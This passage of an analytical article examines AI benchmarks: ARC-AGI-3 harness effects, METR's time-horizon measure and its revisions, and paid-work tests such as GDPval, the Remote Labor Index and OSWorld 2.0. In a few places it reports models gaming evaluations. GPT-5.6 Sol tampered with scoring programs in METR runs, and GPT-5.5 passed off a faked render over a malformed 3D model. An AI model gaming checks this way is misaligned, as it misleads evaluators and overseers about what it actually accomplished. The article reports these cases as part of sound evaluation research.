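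The foundation's paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", as ARC's colour code does. This is strong evidence that Gemini had been trained on ARC material. It doesn't show how much that helped, because the colour code has been public since 2019 and knowing it isn't enough to solve a puzzle.

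ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 reversed that balance, with 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for the competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. ARC Prize never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard.

### Astra's two scores

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model chooses what to write in its visible notes, which carry its ideas forward to later moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning before each visible reply. When the conversation gets long, it uses OpenAI's "compaction" feature, which replaces older material with a summary.

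OpenAI had argued for both features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The official harness at the time discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out afresh. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed these two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

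Astra's results on the semi-private games show a similar effect at every level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two famous scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both use the maximum. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum. Strangely, it also scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with hidden reasoning turned off reasons more in its visible reply, which the harness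 keeps.

Astra's score of 62.7% is the right figure to compare with other companies' models, because all of them were tested on the same Standard harness. The comparison that spread at launch, which TNW admits it also published, was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, but that combines an improvement in the model with a change of harness. The improvement was still large on the Standard harness, where Astra scored eight times as high as Sol and twice as high as Claude Opus 5.

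A common interface can still suit one company's models better than another's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older programming interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The scores behind the headline claim were also not directly comparable, since Sol's 38.3% came from the easier public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private ones.

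The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. A person remembers what she was thinking one move ago, and the participants in San Francisco didn't have to rely on written notes. With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could finish the games.

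ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even with such a minimal interface. That requirement is reasonable, but it also tests skill at choosing what to write down. Astra's notes were often very compact. In one game, it recorded the coordinates of each control and what it did, in a shorthand Astra had made up. The 62.7% score shows that such notes were often not enough, and the 99.9% score shows that Astra could work out nearly all of the games when it didn't have to depend on them.

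In December, thezvi's *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. Only the Standard harness leaves much room for such a successor to improve on GPT-6 Astra's scores.

### Harnesses built for the games

The Provider Adapter relies on general features that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter a proprietary layer that rival developers can't use. These features contain no advice about puzzles, whereas a harness built for ARC-AGI-3 can contain a great deal. With that much advice, a high score may reflect the builder's intelligence more than the model's.

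Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the other public games. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run Python code to search its record of earlier moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it in a variant of the game tr87, but 0.0% both with and without it in bp35. ARC Prize concludes that success on games a harness-builder has seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones, and that specially built harnesses are therefore not a useful way to measure progress towards AGI.

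The two results don't fully support that conclusion. The harness carried over to at least one new game, since tr87 was not among the three the researchers had worked with. People also found bp35 unusually hard, succeeding in 2 of 14 attempts compared with 6 of 12 on tr87. Opus 4.6 may have failed on bp35 because the game was harder rather than because the harness was too specialised. The test does show that a harness can take a model from complete failure to near-perfect play on one game and not help it on another.

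The models receive each screen as text, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its title that perception, not planning, governs results on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize takes the 97.1% as proof that perception is not the limiting factor for the leading models, since Opus 4.6 got the same kind of input in both conditions. That is convincing for tr87, but a harness that lets the model analyse the screen with code might still compensate for poor perception elsewhere.

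### What the score leaves out

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* also notes that the score counts only actions in the game, not internal computation, so a model can consider thousands of possible moves before it makes one. When ARC Prize let Astra write its own code in another harness, Astra built search programs and planners for individual games, including a `maze_solver.py` for tu93.

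The people in the study had about 20 minutes for each game and gained nothing by saving actions, so trying a key was often a better use of their time than thinking about what it might do. Like the people, the models weren't told that actions counted, but they had no comparable reason to hurry. Some of Astra's 51.7% advantage may come from this difference.

ARC Prize describes its choice to count actions as "opinionated". It argues that the number of actions works as a measure for both brains and computers, and captures how much experience a player needs. This is close to Chollet's definition, which divides by experience and doesn't mention computing power. The foundation reports computing costs separately. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while human participants cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. If efficiency includes computation, these figures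 put Astra well behind the human participants.

A more basic problem is that the score counts only the experience a system gains during the game. Chollet's formula also counts what the system learned beforehand, which for a language model is an enormous amount. If one model had been trained on a million invented grid games and another on none, and both finished the private games in the same number of actions, they would get the same score, even though the second would be much more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

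ARC Prize can make such training less useful, but it can't see what companies train on. On its official leaderboard, it aims to discount gains from direct preparation only "to the extent possible". Unfamiliar private games protect well against memorised solutions, but less well against a model that has practised exploring small grid worlds in general, because that habit would help in any new one. Astra's result is consistent with both broad learning ability and a good deal of this kind of practice, and the score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

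*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests of learning efficiency may tie their definition of intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that they measure only aptitude for that class. All 135 games use the same grid and the same few controls, and none involves language, other people or a goal that changes halfway through.

ARC Prize largely accepts this. It says ARC-AGI-3 has a "tightly bounded scope and format", with fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It doesn't treat saturation of the benchmark as "proof of achieving AGI", and doesn't claim that Astra has achieved it.

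Before Astra, however, the foundation had used the gap between people and AI on the same games to declare that "We do not yet have AGI". This is consistent if passing the test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. But a low score is evidence against AGI only if the set-up is fair, and Sol's 7.8% was partly due to a harness that discarded its reasoning after every move. For its next tests, ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

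## Measuring ability by the length of tasks completed

A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a statistical formula predicts that an AI model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in the paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and its chart of time horizons has become one of the best-known in AI. The measure appeals to people partly because most of them have some idea of what a programmer can do in four hours, whereas a score such as Astra's 167 on the ECI has meaning only within that index.

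Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite. This means that the model should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 289 minutes. The time horizon doesn't measure how long Opus 4.5 can work alone or how long it needs to finish a task, because the calculation doesn't include the model's own working time.

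### From timed experts to a curve

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research. The shortest take a person about one second, and the longest take 20 to 30 hours.

METR measures a task's length by timing skilled people as they do it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's advice.

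Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Some tasks are closely related, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

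where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR finds the values of *h* and β that make its actual passes and failures most likely. The main difference from the ECI is that human time takes the place of a difficulty estimated from the models' own scores.

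The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 80% horizon as 27 minutes, which is enough to work out its slope. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, or 3.42 doublings. The function σ gives 80% when its input is about 1.39, so β is 1.39 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. The formula then predicts a task length for any success rate:

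| Success rate | Task length for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 50% | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The 99% horizon in the last row depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. Taken literally, it means that nobody could rely on Opus 4.5 for tasks longer than a few seconds. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail easy ones, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. METR found that other reasonable curves can double a recent model's 80% horizon. If Opus 4.5's 80% horizon doubled to 54 minutes and its 50% horizon stayed the same, its 99% horizon would rise tenfold, to 67 seconds.

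Measuring a 99% success rate directly would require hundreds of runs on tasks with almost no flaws. If the scoring program wrongly rejected correct work on one task in fifty, even a perfect model would score only 98%. The 52-hour figure in the top row is no more reliable, because it is longer than any task in the suite.

### Revisions to the trend

METR's first chart showed the best models' time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. By December 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had reached 40 minutes, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

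In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and others were too easy to pass by exploiting the scoring.

| | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
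| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. The recent rates changed considerably, even though most of the models behind the two trends were the same. A horizon that doubles every 109 days grows about tenfold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made the line steeper. METR's switch to different testing software accounts for only a small share of the change. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, but still considers the new suite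 an improvement.

METR made another revision in March to correct an error in its curve-fitting. The program had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. Strong models pass most of the suite, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the error had exaggerated the best models' horizons. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The slope of 0.41 for Opus 4.5 comes from the older fit, so it is probably a little too low.

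In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) questions whether multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor always raises its difficulty by the same amount. He analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with an item response model that allows difficulty to rise faster over some ranges of human time than others. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes and o1's was about 40, so part of the rapid growth in 2024 may have come from crossing this easier range.

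### Models at the edge of the suite

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Testers can locate a model's limit only if the suite has enough tasks that are too hard for the model, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy", as Lee reports.

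METR used Opus 4.6 to test how much its own choices affected its results. Leaving out the tasks whose questions and solutions are public cut the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of AI research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 passed every time after Opus 4.5 had failed it every time. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally good at that kind of optimisation problem.

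A model's 50% horizon can fall when the model improves, which is awkward for a measure of progress. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, when it had actually failed some. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

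How cheating is scored can matter just as much. METR produced three different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. To see why this choice has large effects, suppose a model makes eight attempts at eight-hour tasks. It completes four properly, fails two, and passes the other two by tampering with the scoring program.

| Treatment of the two cheating runs | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
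|---|---|---|
| Failures | 4 of 8 | 8 hours |
| Left out | 4 of 6 | 27 hours |
| Successes | 6 of 8 | 54 hours |

The last column is calculated with an assumed slope of 0.4 and no other tasks, so a real estimate would change less. Still, none of the three ways to score the runs is obviously right. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly, leaving them out assumes that those tasks were no harder than the rest, and counting them as successes gives the model credit for the wrong skill.

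### Whose working time?

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. METR itself calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. So if one person took eight hours, the true length could easily be anywhere from under 3 hours to 24 hours. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, so it relied on estimates for most of them.

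The estimated lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high, because the highest values in any set of noisy estimates are partly the result of upward errors. When METR tried to correct for this, the best models' horizons fell by about 30%, but METR says it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

METR estimates a task's length using only the times of people who succeeded. Someone who gives up after six hours has no effect on the average, so a hard task can look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. Because this correction raises the horizons and the previous one lowers them, it isn't clear whether the published figures are too high or too low.

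The doubling time is much less fragile, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If METR's experts are all twice as fast as typical professionals, every task should count as twice as long, which doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time the same.

That defence fails if the bias varies with task length. Suppose the best horizon rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, doubling every four months, but METR gave its longest tasks to unusually fast people. If an ordinary expert would take 16 hours to do the eight-hour tasks, the horizon actually doubled every three months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

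The time a task takes also depends on how familiar the person is with the work. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's times represent a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. At that speed, the specialist would finish a 12-hour task in little more than an hour. An employer who wants to know whether a model can replace someone with years of experience in one codebase should therefore use a much shorter human time than METR's.

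### Tidy tasks and the 50% bar

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are too artificial. METR's original paper had listed five systematic differences between the tasks and real work. For example, a program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgments. None of the tasks involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. A model that makes a mistake in a test can usually start again, unlike a programmer who deletes the wrong customer database.

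From this, Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He is right that the chart can't support that forecast by itself, but "almost nothing" goes too far. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Gains on tidy tasks have therefore come with some gains on real ones, though the real tasks were much shorter.

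Marcus criticizes the use of a 50% success rate. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there is still plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks if the required success rate is 80% or 95%. He considers unreliability the central problem of generative AI, which a chart based on 50% success doesn't address.

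METR also publishes 80% horizons, which support Marcus's point about the remaining room. Naam gives Mythos Preview's as four hours, well within the range of the suite. But the 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate, as Witkin acknowledges, so the required success rate affects the length of the horizons much more than how fast they grow. Horizons at higher success rates are also harder to measure. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable curves that METR tried differed by a factor of about 1.5 on the 50% horizon and 2 on the 80% horizon. The difference would presumably be larger still at 95%.

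The usefulness of a 50% success rate depends on whether the failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some of them. If a model has an even chance on every attempt and a program can check the answer, five attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time. More attempts won't help if the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. The time horizon is the same in both cases. Opus 4.6 passed several of METR's public tasks on every attempt and failed at least one other task every time, so repeated attempts would help less than the 97% figure suggests.

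Marcus also points out that the chart covers software development, not general intelligence. A 16-hour horizon doesn't show that Mythos can do most things a person can do in 16 hours. His example is watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. This is the most important limit for judging progress towards AGI, because time horizons show how far a model can get with long projects in one field, and its horizon in another could be very different.

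### The update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. METR also introduced an additional index called MCI.

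GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes them from the news site The Information. Both press accounts say the original trend was a doubling every four months, but METR's first chart showed a doubling every seven months.

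A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. In January METR had reported doubling times of 89 days for the period since 2024 and 131 days for the period since 2023. The new figure falls between these, so it doesn't by itself indicate that progress has sped up or slowed down. It fits the earlier results fairly well. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and at the new rate the best model would reach about 46 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra. The agreement is only rough, because the two task suites differ and the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain.

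Naam reports another estimate, by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd used AECI, Anthropic's capability index, to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such a calculation relies on the past relation between index scores and METR's horizons, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, understandably, since having three people do one 40-hour task takes three weeks of skilled work, and some of them may fail. But if the new estimates are as noisy as the old ones, a task listed at 40 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate or underestimate long projects would not. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error as large as the differences between individual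 people shifts horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours.

The open-ended tasks partly address the complaint about tidy tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. Designing evaluations is realistic AI research and requires judgment about what is worth measuring.

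Press accounts differ on how well the models did at designing evaluations. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have improved from what METR calls "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar". These statements could both be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful to METR, for example by being competent but unoriginal. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, which is hard to reconcile with "borderline above".

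Models may do better at coding than at tasks that require judgment partly because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and these tasks are also the easiest to include in a test suite. The older time horizons are therefore based on the kind of work that models have practiced most effectively. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tasks, was not surprised that models fall short on them.

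Matt Putz, a co-author of the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A program can check thousands of coding attempts overnight, but a researcher has to read each proposed evaluation to judge its quality, and another researcher may disagree.

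## Tests made from paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", and one way to test AI models against that definition is to give them tasks that people do for pay. Researchers choose a sample of jobs, collect tasks from people who do them, and have professionals judge the models' output. Two such tests, published in autumn 2025, gave results that seemed to contradict each other. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against experienced professionals on GDPval, but it completed 1.7% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index to a standard that a client would accept.

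### How GDPval chose its tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI chose the occupations for *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they looked for the occupations with the highest total wages that consist mainly of digital work. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation, and the team had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label every task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, after weighting each task by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 occupations selected together earn about $3 trillion a year.

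People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that the professional produced in response. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote for a prospective client.

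The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The main results come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation. Each task in the subset takes a professional nearly seven hours on average. Five tasks can't represent a whole occupation very well. The subset covers 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that the team counted, or about 14%.

### Comparing the model's work with a professional's

To grade a task, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. Grading takes over an hour on average. The grader may still guess which deliverables came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

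The main result is how often the model's work beats or ties with the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best rate at launch, 47.6%. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). Some newer scores use a different scale. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on the second version of GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs. When Brand and Burnham described GDPval-AA, an AI judge compared models' outputs only with each other, not with human work. Such a rating shows which model is better, but can't be converted into a win rate against professionals.

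Two human graders who judged the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so a single verdict is not very reliable. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore collected nine comparisons per task for each model. Averaging reduces the noise, but random verdicts still pull every win rate towards 50%, which makes a weak model look somewhat better than it is and a strong one somewhat worse.

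A deliverable that loses to a human's may still be good enough to use. When other professionals reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they judged about 29% to be bad or catastrophic and preferred another 23% to the human version. The rest were acceptable but weaker. About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 2% of all its work was catastrophic, which is roughly one task every eleven weeks for an office that gives it one task each working day.

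Checking the work also takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time per task for a professional who tries the model once and redoes the work if it isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time to review its output, *w* is its win rate and *H* is the time a professional needs to do the task alone. GPT-5 took under five minutes, reviewing took 109 minutes and the professional needed 404. With a win rate of 39%, the total is about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional if nobody checked its work, but only 1.12 times as fast with checking and redoing. GPT-4o won so rarely that using it would have slowed the professional down.

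If *w* were 74% and the other figures stayed the same, the professional would be about 1.85 times as fast. The formula assumes that she redoes every losing deliverable from scratch, which lowers the estimate because many were acceptable. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which raises the estimate. Only trials with real workers can show whether they save this much time in practice.

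### What the prompt gives away

In GDPval, the model receives a single prompt with all the information it needs and hands in its work without asking questions. Graders rated 89% of the tasks in the subset as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. But at work, someone usually has to find out what the client wants, or which of last year's spreadsheets is the right one, before anyone can write such clear instructions.

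Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the tasks, so its scores can't be compared with the main results.

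GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, confidential personal information, a company's own software or communication with other people.

### Whole projects from freelancers

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from work that already existed (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After filtering, 240 projects remained, including product animations, architectural plans, music arrangements and interactive charts. On average, the original work had cost $633 and taken 29 hours, though half the projects took less than 11.5 hours.

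An AI agent receives the written brief and the input files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Manus, the best agent at launch, completed six of the 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 completed four. Manus's six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper jobs. Many failures were obvious, such as corrupt or empty files, or an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

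The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is easier to reach when nearly all the work fails. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues did audit every deliverable the evaluators accepted. They expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

By the summer of 2026, the best automation rate had risen to 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports this rate for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An initial figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22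 projects.

Some of the increase may come from a better set-up. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Agents in the 2026 tests had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work before submission. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because it costs more to run. But the longer time limit and additional software were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, so they can't explain most of the rise.

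The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice, and current AI agents are weak at using 3D software.

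### Why the two tests disagreed

The gap was still wide in February 2026, when Brand and Burnham compared the two tests with APEX-Agents, a third test of professional work:

| Test | Kind of work | Average time for a person | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |
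| RLI | Mostly multimedia projects | 29 hours | 4% |

Length alone can't account for the gap in scores, although RLI projects take about four times as long as GDPval tasks. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet models score lower on it than on GDPval, partly because its makers revised the tasks to make them harder for models. Win rates on GDPval fall as tasks get longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on RLI projects that took people longer, so it rejected the idea of calculating time horizons from RLI results. A model that can write a long program in minutes may still fail to transcribe a piece of music that a musician could transcribe quickly.

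The kind of output each test requires better explains the gap in scores. GDPval mostly involves producing documents, spreadsheets and slides. The RLI excluded work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming, and kept many projects in video, design and 3D modelling. Models were generally weaker at visual work than at text. The harness probably widened the gap, since GPT-5 had suitable tools for office files on GDPval, whereas agents on the RLI had to use less capable alternatives to programs such as Photoshop.

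A stricter pass mark is probably not the reason, because a slightly weaker deliverable counts as a loss on GDPval but could pass on the RLI if a reasonable client would accept it.

Both results can therefore be right about the work they cover, and whether a claim about "most economically valuable work" is true depends on how much of each kind the economy contains. February's best scores would average 39% if paid work were split evenly between tasks like GDPval's and tasks like the RLI's, and 67% if nine-tenths of it were like GDPval's.

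### Full completion and partial credit

The scoring rule can create an equally large gap within a single test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its makers devised most of them from tutorials, online discussions and their own work, so the tasks resemble paid jobs less than the RLI's projects do. In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It has to find the right amount in a pile of receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, respond to a new message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

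Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of a task's available credit that a model earns. The full-completion rate is the share of tasks on which the model earns full credit.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning a partial score of 54.8% on the same runs. Completed tasks contributed 20.6 points of that partial score, and the other 34.2 came from unfinished tasks, on which the model earned 43% of the credit on average.

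OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit. The proper comparison is with 54.8%, not with Opus 4.8's 20.6%, which would make it look as if AI became more than three times as good in one summer. Even the comparison with 54.8% requires the same tasks and a similar harness. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, reports scores for only 82 of the 108 tasks, from a version of the test released in August.

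Astra's full-completion rate can't be worked out from its partial score of 72.6%. A model that earned 72.6% of the credit on every task would complete none of them, while one that earned either full credit or none on each task would complete 72.6%. A small gain in partial credit can also mean a large gain in completed tasks. Suppose each task has 27 checkpoints, and a model has an independent 95% chance of passing each one. Its average partial score is 95%, but it completes only 25% of tasks (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). At 99% per checkpoint, it completes 76%. Real failures must be more concentrated in particular tasks, because Opus 4.8 would have completed almost no tasks if they were independent.

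The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for professional tasks, reports both pass rates and partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 passes more tasks than Astra (43.4% to 42.6%), but Astra earns more partial credit (73.1% to 71.6%). The pass rate is the better guide for someone who wants finished work, but partial credit may matter more to someone who plans to complete the work herself.

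### Do economic benchmarks measure anything extra?

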